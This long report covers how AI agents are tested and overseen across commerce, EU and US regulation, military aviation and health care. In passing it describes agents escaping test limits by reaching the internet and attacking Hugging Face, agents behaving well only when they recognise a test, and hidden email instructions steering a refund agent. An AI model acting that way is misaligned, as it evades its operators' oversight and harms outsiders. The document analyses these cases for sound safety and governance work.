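Even a large test can miss rare failures. Anthropic's first scan of its hacking tests found incidents in six of about 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 30,000 independent runs would have about a 28% chance of containing no incidents.

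The shop would need more than ten years to collect 30,000 runs from its own customers, but it can limit the cost of a failure much sooner by capping refunds. With a $50 cap and a failure rate of at most 1%, wrong refunds would cost at most about $1,460 a year on average. A refund cap doesn't limit the harm from a leaked address list, though, so actions that can't be undone should require approval the longest.

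### What breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that every run is an independent draw from the conditions of live use, and testers can easily break that assumption. A team might reach 30,000 runs by repeating 300 complaints 100 times each. If failure depends mainly on the complaint, the test has sampled only 300 cases, and the limit for new complaints is still close to 1%. Runs that share a message board or leftover accounts aren't independent either.

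The count restarts when the model changes, and may also restart when the harness or instructions change. OpenAI's experiments with its Codex harness and instructions suggest that such changes could alter a rate of misconduct a hundredfold, even with the same model.

New tasks put a floor under the limit. If a share *s* of live jobs are of a kind the test never included, and the agent might fail all of them, the limit becomes

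*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3/*n*.

If 2% of live jobs are of a kind the test runs didn't cover, 30,000 runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2.01%. Another million runs of the kinds already tested would only lower that limit to about 2%.

Test awareness can make most of a test record uninformative. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it believes it is being tested, and believes this in a share *b* of *n* runs. Only the other runs are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that case is 3/((1 − *b*)*n*). If the agent recognises 99% of 30,000 runs as tests, the limit is 1%, the same as for 300 unrecognised runs. Testers rarely know *b*, which is a good reason to give more weight to shadow mode and supervised live use, where the inputs are real.

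Scoring has a similar effect. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

### The EU's two routes

A company can usually decide when an agent moves from one stage to the next. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 limits this freedom for high-risk systems. The Act covers tests in real-world conditions, but not tests in a laboratory or simulation before a system goes on the market. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing eligibility for public benefits. Sorting refunds isn't among them, so the shop could go through all five stages under ordinary consumer and data protection law. A company testing an agent that ranks job applicants would have to choose between a regulatory sandbox, under Article 57, and real-world testing outside one, under Articles 60 and 61.

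| | Regulatory sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Developers whom the authority admits | Developers of high-risk systems |
| Plan | The developer and the authority agree it, and the authority supervises | The developer submits it for approval. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out |
| Consent | The authority agrees the safeguards for any real-world test | Each participant gives informed consent beforehand and may withdraw at any time, with a narrow exception for law enforcement |
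| Time limit | Set for each project, and extendable | Six months, with one extension of up to six more |
| Reversibility | The authority can suspend the test if it can't reduce a significant risk | People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions |
| Liability | The developer is liable for damage to others, but pays no administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith | The developer is liable for damage, with no protection from fines |

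If a serious incident occurs during a test outside a sandbox, the developer has to report it and reduce the risk at once, or else suspend or end the test.

The rules on consent and reversibility are easier to apply to systems that advise people than to agents. For example, a company can ask job applicants for consent because it knows who they are, and it can reconsider a rejected applicant while the post is still open. Neither condition is easy to meet when an agent can email strangers. Keeping the agent in shadow mode or requiring approval for each action makes both easier to meet. Article 60 wouldn't have governed UK AISI's July test even if it had taken place in the EU, because hacking exercises aren't among the listed uses.

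The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, widened access to both routes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August as the date the extended testing provisions began to apply.

Article 60 used to cover only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Some health regulators run separate sandboxes for these devices. For vehicles, aircraft and certain other products, each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework of detailed requirements and notify the European Commission. Developers in a sandbox no longer need a separate plan for real-world testing, because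 it becomes part of the sandbox plan.

The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. The sandbox covers systems that the Office supervises directly, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An agent from a large model developer could therefore go to the AI Office, while a hiring agent built by a small firm on another company's model would go to a national authority.

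That authority may not have a sandbox yet. The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to set one up, but FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that negotiators agreed in May to allow another year. Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023 created a pilot sandbox for high-risk systems before the Act was adopted. In a country without a sandbox, a developer can still apply to test under Article 60.

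### The US practices on control incidents

The United States requires no comparable permission for the tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. On 16 October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order directs agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

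The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee it. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when its agents were reaching the internet through the package service, well before they attacked Hugging Face. UK AISI's July incident would count even though its prompt gave no rules for using the internet. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

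The agencies treat actions caused by a hostile outsider differently. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund a stranger and the agent obeys, they regard the refund as instructed. The distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but responders may not know the cause when an alarm goes off, and they have to stop the agent either way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

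The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the advice on preparation corresponds to faults that this summer's incidents exposed:

- use infrastructure only once, and confine communication between agents to intended channels;
- state the scope and restrictions of each task;
- permit connections only to listed addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway;
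- expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

The agencies also recommend testing the controls with both people and AI agents before relying on the controls. They advise using agents in these tests only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice to have people verify the key facts after an incident and cross-check them with models from a different family. A model from the same family might accept the same excuse as the agent it is investigating. The advice on recovery is to rebuild from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and network rules work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July with one package service still connected to the internet, and agents were back online by the end of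 the next day. Testing the outgoing connections before the restart might have revealed that route.

Permission comes from inside the organisation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and that one risk assessment can cover several runs. This makes a named group accountable, but that group isn't independent of the test's results. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, but auditors can't stop a test under a voluntary scheme.

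Under the reporting practices, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices are written for laboratories and give little help to the outsiders their agents reach. He sells services to such outsiders, but the practices' stated audience supports his point. A company in Hugging Face's position would learn from them what it should be told about an intrusion, but not how to detect one on its own.

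Each organisation also sets its own severity scores, because the agencies have left a common scale to future work. Until that scale exists, incident counts from different laboratories won't be comparable.

### Singapore's trial with Google

A government can also take part in testing an agent for its own services. In August 2025, three Singapore government agencies and Google began a roughly four-month trial of agents that work through a screen. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses, chosen to cover different levels of risk.

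The first task was to check government websites. Testers planted inactive pages, leftover filler text and links to unfinished versions of a site, and the agent identified them correctly. It also tested response times and search functions. An agent that only reads pages can do little damage, and testers can score it clearly against the faults they planted. That score doesn't show how often the agent would report faults on working pages, which determines how much staff time it saves.

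In the second use, agents tested the safety of other AI systems, such as chatbots that the government planned to release. The agents worked across several languages and formats and greatly reduced manual effort. The Cyber Security Agency calls them reliable but not entirely free of errors. An error could let an unsafe chatbot through, so staff would need to check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

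The third use was helping people apply for social assistance. The agent guided applicants or social workers through complicated forms, which could reduce the need for helplines and follow-up calls about incomplete applications. This use carries the most risk because it involves personal data, and a mistake could cost someone money they need. In the EU, an agent that decided who was eligible would be high-risk, but one that only helped fill in the form might not be.

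The favourable results are better evidence that the uses are feasible than that they are ready, because the published summary gives no error rates or numbers of runs and Google helped to lead the trial. The difficulties are more informative. Agents that rely on screenshots may need another source of information for text-heavy pages. Hidden instructions were the most prominent security concern, and the trial also raised questions about privacy and human oversight.

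The participants therefore concluded that, in the later stages, higher-risk actions may need approval beforehand, while staff can review lower-risk ones afterwards if the outcome is reversible and the people affected have a way to get it corrected. For social assistance, the agent might save a draft but wait for the applicant's approval before submitting it. A submitted form may be reversible in principle, but correcting it would not undo the hardship of a family that had already gone two months without a payment.

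### Whether sandboxes weaken the rules

In an EU regulatory sandbox, a company that follows its plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the AI Act but still has to compensate anyone it harms. This partly answers the objection that sandboxes let companies try unproven systems on the public under lighter rules. Singapore's trial, which used the word "sandbox" more loosely, produced advice on oversight, and its summary mentions no exemption from any law.

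Supporters reply that authorities can't write sensible rules for agents they have never seen at work. Singapore's distinction between approval beforehand and review afterwards is a modest example of what they can learn. Singh and colleagues caution that the technical value of supervised experimentation depends on the experiment it documents. An authority that approves a plan and files the report learns little if the test wasn't adequately monitored.

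The evidence is also selective, because companies volunteer, authorities choose among them, and under the Act an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but a company can keep the details of an embarrassing result private. The Omnibus gives the critics another argument, because it extended real-world testing to more products a year before the new deadline for the national sandboxes, which could have supplied evidence about such testing. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the same law postponed parts of the Act.

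The supporters' case is therefore strongest when other developers and regulators can read about the failures. Before admitting applicants, an authority could ask them to agree to publish the exit report with trade secrets removed. It could also list the trials it stopped alongside those that finished.

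## Test environments for defence

Military testers also move AI from simulation to supervised use in stages, but evidence is harder for them to gather. An opponent who learns how an AI-flown aircraft turns will change tactics, so a good test result can stop being valid even if the aircraft stays the same. Real examples are scarce because air forces seldom fight at close range. Testers also do not fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft to check whether software can evade them, so they simulate the weapons and often the enemy. Much of the data is secret, so outsiders cannot check the results. Control also passes through a chain of command, and everyone in it needs to know whether a person or the AI is in charge.

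The main physical example is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force calls the AI systems it tests there "agents", although they issue flight commands instead of calling software tools. They are learned controllers, mostly trained by trial and error in simulation. A typical one receives the aircraft's speed, height and position and outputs a roll rate and a load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and its crew in multiples of gravity (g).

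### From the simulator to the cockpit

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In August 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The Washington Times (2024) points out that the agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent that ignores the minimum distance between aircraft can attack in ways a human pilot would avoid, so the result was poor evidence of how the agent would perform in a real fight.

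Shield AI, one of the developers, describes in *Autonomy for the World* how engineers then test an agent in a detailed physical simulation before connecting it to real aircraft hardware on the ground. On the X-62A, Lockheed Martin software passes the aircraft's state to the agent and converts the agent's commands into a form the flight controls can use. Engineers can check this connection in a hardware-in-the-loop test before a flight.

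The original plan for DARPA's ACE programme included a phase with smaller aircraft. Skipping it saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot on board was ready to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested its own agents in the same period, and The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights for the two programmes together.

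### Over 200 limits

The X-62A could carry unproven software because a separate safety system protected the aircraft. According to The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says this protection meant that no AI test was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

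The fixed safety system also let engineers change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Defense News (2024) reports that engineers sometimes uploaded new software during flights. Over DARPA's 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

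These changes limit what the flights show about any one agent. Even after 21 trouble-free flights by an unchanged agent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight. The safety trips have a record of more than two decades, so there is much stronger evidence that the aircraft could be flown safely during these tests than that any of the agents was safe by itself.

An older aircraft's safety system may not suit a new controller. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that first flew under the control of learned agents in July 2023. The aircraft had three layers of protection. The first limited the agent's commands and disconnected the agent if speed or height went out of bounds. The second was the agent itself, which had learned to stay within limits and could disable itself.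 The third was a remote pilot, who could switch the agent off, following agreed rules for aborting a test.

The analysts assumed that the agent could do anything at any time, and found three gaps:

- The command limiter checked each command separately. It could not block an unsafe combination, or a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- Testers could not easily change the speed and height at which the aircraft disconnected the agent. To check the mechanism in flight, they would have had to approach the real limits.
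- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

The last gap matters because a test conductor, a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and a pilot in a nearby aircraft coordinated by voice. If the remote pilot believes the agent is flying when it isn't, a correct order can come too late. Bowers and Thomas found the three layers effective but imperfect, and they recommend doing the analysis during design. Here the design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures.

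### Blending the commands

A safety trip ends the manoeuvre, which is a drawback when testing flight close to a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on the X-62A, that takes over gradually. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn.

Let *h*(*x*) be the margin between the aircraft's state *x* and the nearest limit, and let φ(θ, *x*) be the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The system calculates

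*h*ᵢ(*x*) = min{*h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for θ from 0 to *T*},

where *T* is how far ahead it looks and *h*_b is zero or more if the aircraft has completed the turn safely. If *h*ᵢ is positive, the aircraft can still escape without crossing a limit. The system then combines the pilot's command with the backup command:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*_pilot + λ*u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*ᵢ)).

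The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. Suppose the pilot asks for 4 g and the backup turn needs 2 g. When λ reaches 0.25, the aircraft receives a command for 3.5 g. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the command is 2 g.

The school flew 14 test points (planned manoeuvres under set conditions) in five flights in September 2024. The limits covered load, height and the boundary of a permitted area. In one test, a pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and descend below 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between those heights. A human pilot gave the commands in all the tests. Deliberate attempts to break the limits are a demanding check, but a learned controller might produce combinations of commands that no pilot would think to try.

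### Results against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second apart. A safety pilot would have had very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so the rules about distance had to work without the pilot intervening.

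The safety pilots never had to use that switch during the dogfights, but automatic safety trips may still have occurred. According to Defense News, officials declined to say how often the AI won because they wanted to demonstrate safe testing. That was a reasonable first aim, but it leaves the public without a score to judge the AI's skill.

The closest thing to a published result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He pressed a button to start the AI in about 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three versions of the AI flew and that Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

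This is a passenger's impression of a small sample. If 12 engagements had ended with six wins for each side, the 95% interval for the AI's chance of winning would be about 21% to 79%. Each version would have had only about four attempts. The result is enough to show that the AI is not hopeless in a real aircraft, but not enough to rank it against human pilots.

### Missiles and live sensors

The Have Remy project trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin made dozens of agents and trained them in simplified scenarios with randomised conditions. Training on many slightly different simulations is meant to prepare an agent to handle the real aircraft as one more variation. According to The Aviationist, the agents trained on billions of simulated missions and then flew in a detailed F-16 simulator before students at the Test Pilot School tested them in flight.

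The flights covered more than 100 test points. Engineers adjusted the simulation to match the aircraft's real behaviour and sent new versions to the X-62A within hours. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project repeated this cycle many times or completed it only once. Lockheed says the tests demonstrated a robust transfer from simulation to flight, but the number of test points doesn't show how many missiles the agents would have evaded. It is also unclear how closely the scenario represented jamming and decoys, which a real escape may depend on.

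Until 2026, the AI generally received simulated data about its target. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers simulated this data to test one problem at a time, since real sensor data is noisy and incomplete. In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT programme gave an agent live data from an infrared sensor that tracks an aircraft by its heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights.

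This closes one of the largest gaps between simulation and live use, because the AI now has to act on a target whose measured position may jump or disappear. But Lockheed doesn't say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. It also says the sensor feeds are classified, so other researchers can't rerun the agent on them.

| Test | Opponent | What officials or the developer published | What remains unpublished |
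|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Safe flights with no major issues | How the results differed from simulation |
| September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Closest distance and speed, no use of the safety switch | Who won |
| May 2024 | Crewed F-16 | "Roughly an even fight" in 10 to 12 situations | A score for each version |
| Have Remy | Missile scenarios | More than 100 test points | The share of missiles evaded |
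| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | T-38 jet | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Failed attempts and the sensor data |

A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed another developer's agent and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force also plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern data links to the X-62. Each upgrade will give agents richer information and will need its own comparison with simulation.

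### What simulation missed

DARPA acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results" after the first flights but didn't describe them. Singletary and colleagues give a rare measured example of such a difference. In their mathematical model, the aircraft's load rises smoothly towards the commanded value without exceeding it, so limiting the command to 4 g should have kept the load within its limits. In flight, the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded to commands with a delay.

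The paper describes the test as a success, and such a small error may do no harm. But the error shows that a mathematical guarantee depends on the model it is based on, which in this case treated the aircraft as a single point and left out the wind. Testers can allow for such errors by setting the software's limit slightly inside the real one, but they can find out how much room to leave only by flying the aircraft.

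This method cannot measure the difference between a simulated enemy and a real one. The agents that played the adversary in December 2022 were American, as were the F-16 pilots in later tests. A foreign air force may have different missiles and tactics, and has no reason to make them available for testing.

### Agents that plan operations

The armed forces also want AI to help commanders plan. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a planning project for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Defense One (2025) reports that the project combines language models, simulations and wargames, with software from Anduril and Microsoft. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios" and refine the resulting plans.

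The announcement described a purpose but gave no test results, and the contract's value is undisclosed. If similar models write the plan and play the enemy, they may miss the same problems, as an agent and its simulated user can. Human opponents or a separately built model would test the plan better.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments compare people and software on battle management decisions. DASH 2 took place in Las Vegas in July 2025 at a unit that tests new tools under conditions meant to resemble real operations. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The Air Force rates the software's accuracy as equal to people's. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says changing one algorithm would have raised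 this to more than 90%.

If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. Checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours, so the speed is useful only if the software can pick out a few good options. The higher figure is an estimate made after the event, and a new set of problems might expose a different fault. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the press release's enthusiasm with a more measured official assessment given soon afterwards.

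DASH 3 asked for whole courses of action, which had to take account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best machine solutions |

The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of them against typical human performance. The headline figures are also given without the number of plans. If 29 of 30 plans were valid, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to almost 100%, whereas 970 of 1,000 would put it between roughly 96% and 98%. Also missing is who scored the plans and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. This matters because even experienced officers can disagree about whether a plan is "tactically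 valid". The 48% for people is low enough to need an explanation. They may have had unfamiliar tools or too little time, or the scoring may have been unusually strict.

Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said it saw no hallucinations (invented facts) in DASH 3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Both accounts can be true, since a plan can contain only real aircraft and bases and still send the wrong sensor for the weather. A validity score measures whether a plan could be carried out. To learn whether it would succeed, testers have to run it against an opponent who is free to respond.

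### Rules for testing and later changes

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version). It requires realistic testing before use, including against adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. The operator's controls must give clear feedback on the system's status and a clear way to switch functions on and off. The XQ-58A's ambiguous "autonomy mode" display is the kind of problem this rule addresses.

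After a weapon passes its first operational tests, the directive requires new testing whenever the system changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work. This would be a heavy burden for software updated as often as the X-62A's. A test aircraft can accept quick updates because it has a safety pilot and separate limits. An uncrewed combat aircraft would need its safety features rechecked for each new version, and the directive calls for automated tests where feasible.

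The directive applies to weapons, so a planning tool that only advises staff generally falls outside it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, covers defence AI of all kinds and treats testing and assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life, including in service. For a planning tool, this could mean recording which recommendations staff reject and checking whether the rejection rate rises when the tool meets a new region or opponent. Neither document sets a general pass mark, such as a maximum failure rate, so the people who plan and approve a test decide how strict it is.

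### Speed and test capacity

Supporters of faster fielding argue that if an opponent changes tactics every few months, an agent that spends three years in testing may enter service prepared for tactics the opponent no longer uses. HAVE HEAT's agents went through integration and ground testing in three months, and Have Remy's engineers corrected faults in hours. Supporters also argue that early use by real units would show developers problems that don't appear in a laboratory.

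Critics can answer that testing capacity is already scarce. There is only one X-62A, and DARPA's 21 flights took about ten months. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. More simulated missions can't replace that capacity, because they repeat any errors in how the simulation models the enemy.

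The X-62A's independent safety limits partly address both sides' concerns. They allow quick changes while protecting the crew and the aircraft, but they don't test whether the AI can win. Similar limits are hard to set for planning software, because a monitor has nothing like a minimum height to check a plan against. The case for speed is therefore weaker for planning tools until the armed forces publish who judged the plans and how they fared against a capable human opponent.

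## Test environments for health care

A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, whereas a shop usually knows within days whether a refund was correct. Many patients also recover whatever treatment they receive. To measure an AI system's effect on health, testers therefore need many patients or a substitute measure, such as an expert's opinion of the notes.

Medical records are private, so testers can't simply copy a hospital's database into a sandbox. Patients have to consent to research, sometimes while they are ill and in a hurry. Clinicians who come to trust an agent may approve its mistakes, and a test in the first month won't show how closely they will check its work a year later.

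### One potassium order

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital record system using the histories of 100 Stanford patients. The histories come from a research database with shifted dates and no names or addresses, and the benchmark adds invented names and record numbers. The system holds about 785,000 entries, including test results, diagnoses and drug orders. Agents read and write through FHIR, a standard that hospital software uses to exchange data, so an agent that works in the simulation could in principle connect to a real hospital.

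Two physicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories. One asks the agent to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The instructions call for 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and the latest result is 3.2:

1. The agent sends a read request for the patient's potassium results and picks the most recent.
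2. It calculates the dose as (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq.
3. It sends a write request for the order, with the patient's number, the drug's code and the dose.
4. It ends the exchange, and hand-written rules check the contents of the write request.

An order for 10 mEq would fail. But the harness never passes the order to the record system. It checks only that the request is readable, then returns a success message to the agent. It works this way because restarting the record system takes about 90 seconds, or seven and a half hours for all 300 tasks, and unchanged records don't need to be reset. The drawback is that an agent that looks up its own order, as a careful clinician might, won't find it and may order a second dose. *PhysicianBench* (2026) avoids this by checking the record after the agent has changed it. Its tasks are also longer and come from real consultations.

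The first scores, from early 2025, are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best, with 69.67%. It succeeded on 85% of the tasks that only required reading and 54% of those that required writing. It completed every one-step task but only 23% of those with three or more steps. Some answers failed because of their format. When asked for a blood sugar measure, one model replied "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" and failed because the scoring required the number alone. A doctor would have accepted that answer but not a wrong dose, so a hospital choosing an agent would need separate counts of formatting errors and clinical errors.

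According to *Medmarks* (2026), a second version of MedAgentBench added tools for arithmetic and formatting, and a memory that gains an instruction after each failure. A higher score on this version may therefore reflect a better harness rather than a better model. With the memory switched on, one task's result can also depend on the tasks before it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has far more items, with 2,931 questions from clinicians, but it tests only whether an agent can find answers in the records.

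The patients in these benchmarks exist only as records. In AgentClinic, a multimodal benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, a language model plays the patient. The agent plays the doctor and must ask about symptoms, request tests and reach a diagnosis, sometimes with the help of medical images. This tests whether the agent asks the right questions, which a benchmark that supplies the complete record can't do. AgentClinic doesn't cover what happens after the diagnosis, including whether the patient takes the medication and recovers. The simulated patient also works from a written case, so it won't report symptoms that the case leaves out.

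### Alerts that nobody saw

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often have no specialist to consult. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

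*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Patients had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers research on their data, and the ethics committee did not require separate consent for this study.

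Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden, for clinicians without access, so that it could compare them with clinicians who saw the alerts. At the start, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were acting on few of them. Penda then improved the software, coached staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

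Watching clinicians at work also revealed a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many clinics used the tool at once, it responded so slowly that its advice arrived after the clinician had made a decision. Penda's engineers reduced the average response time to less than three seconds.

Shadow mode is harder to justify in a clinic than in a shop. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts without showing them to the clinician. Penda had a reason to hide the alerts, because it was still testing whether they were worth showing. A test could instead send the most dangerous kinds of alert to a supervising doctor, though this would make the comparison less clean. Turning alerts on also doesn't guarantee that clinicians see them. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with access, during the early weeks when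 red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen.

### Fewer errors, uncertain benefit

To measure quality, 108 physicians used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for March and April, after coaching began.

| Part of the visit | Fall in errors | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
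| Taking the history | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% | 13.9 |

These are relative reductions. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by 1/13.9, or 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the rate fell from about 57% to about 49%, so the raters still found a treatment error in about half of all visits.

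The physicians' ratings served as the standard, but when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Visits with AI Consult were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it.

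About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also hard to interpret, because those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been pleased to get a prescription. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the study's researchers worked for Penda.

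A stricter test followed at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures". That figure is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

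The trial was too small to settle the matter. With failures at about 2%, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of

√(0.021 × 0.979 × (1/4,693 + 1/4,654)) ≈ 0.3 percentage points,

before any allowance for patients who shared a clinician. The trial's own estimate of the benefit is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or 0.5 points. A co-author told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

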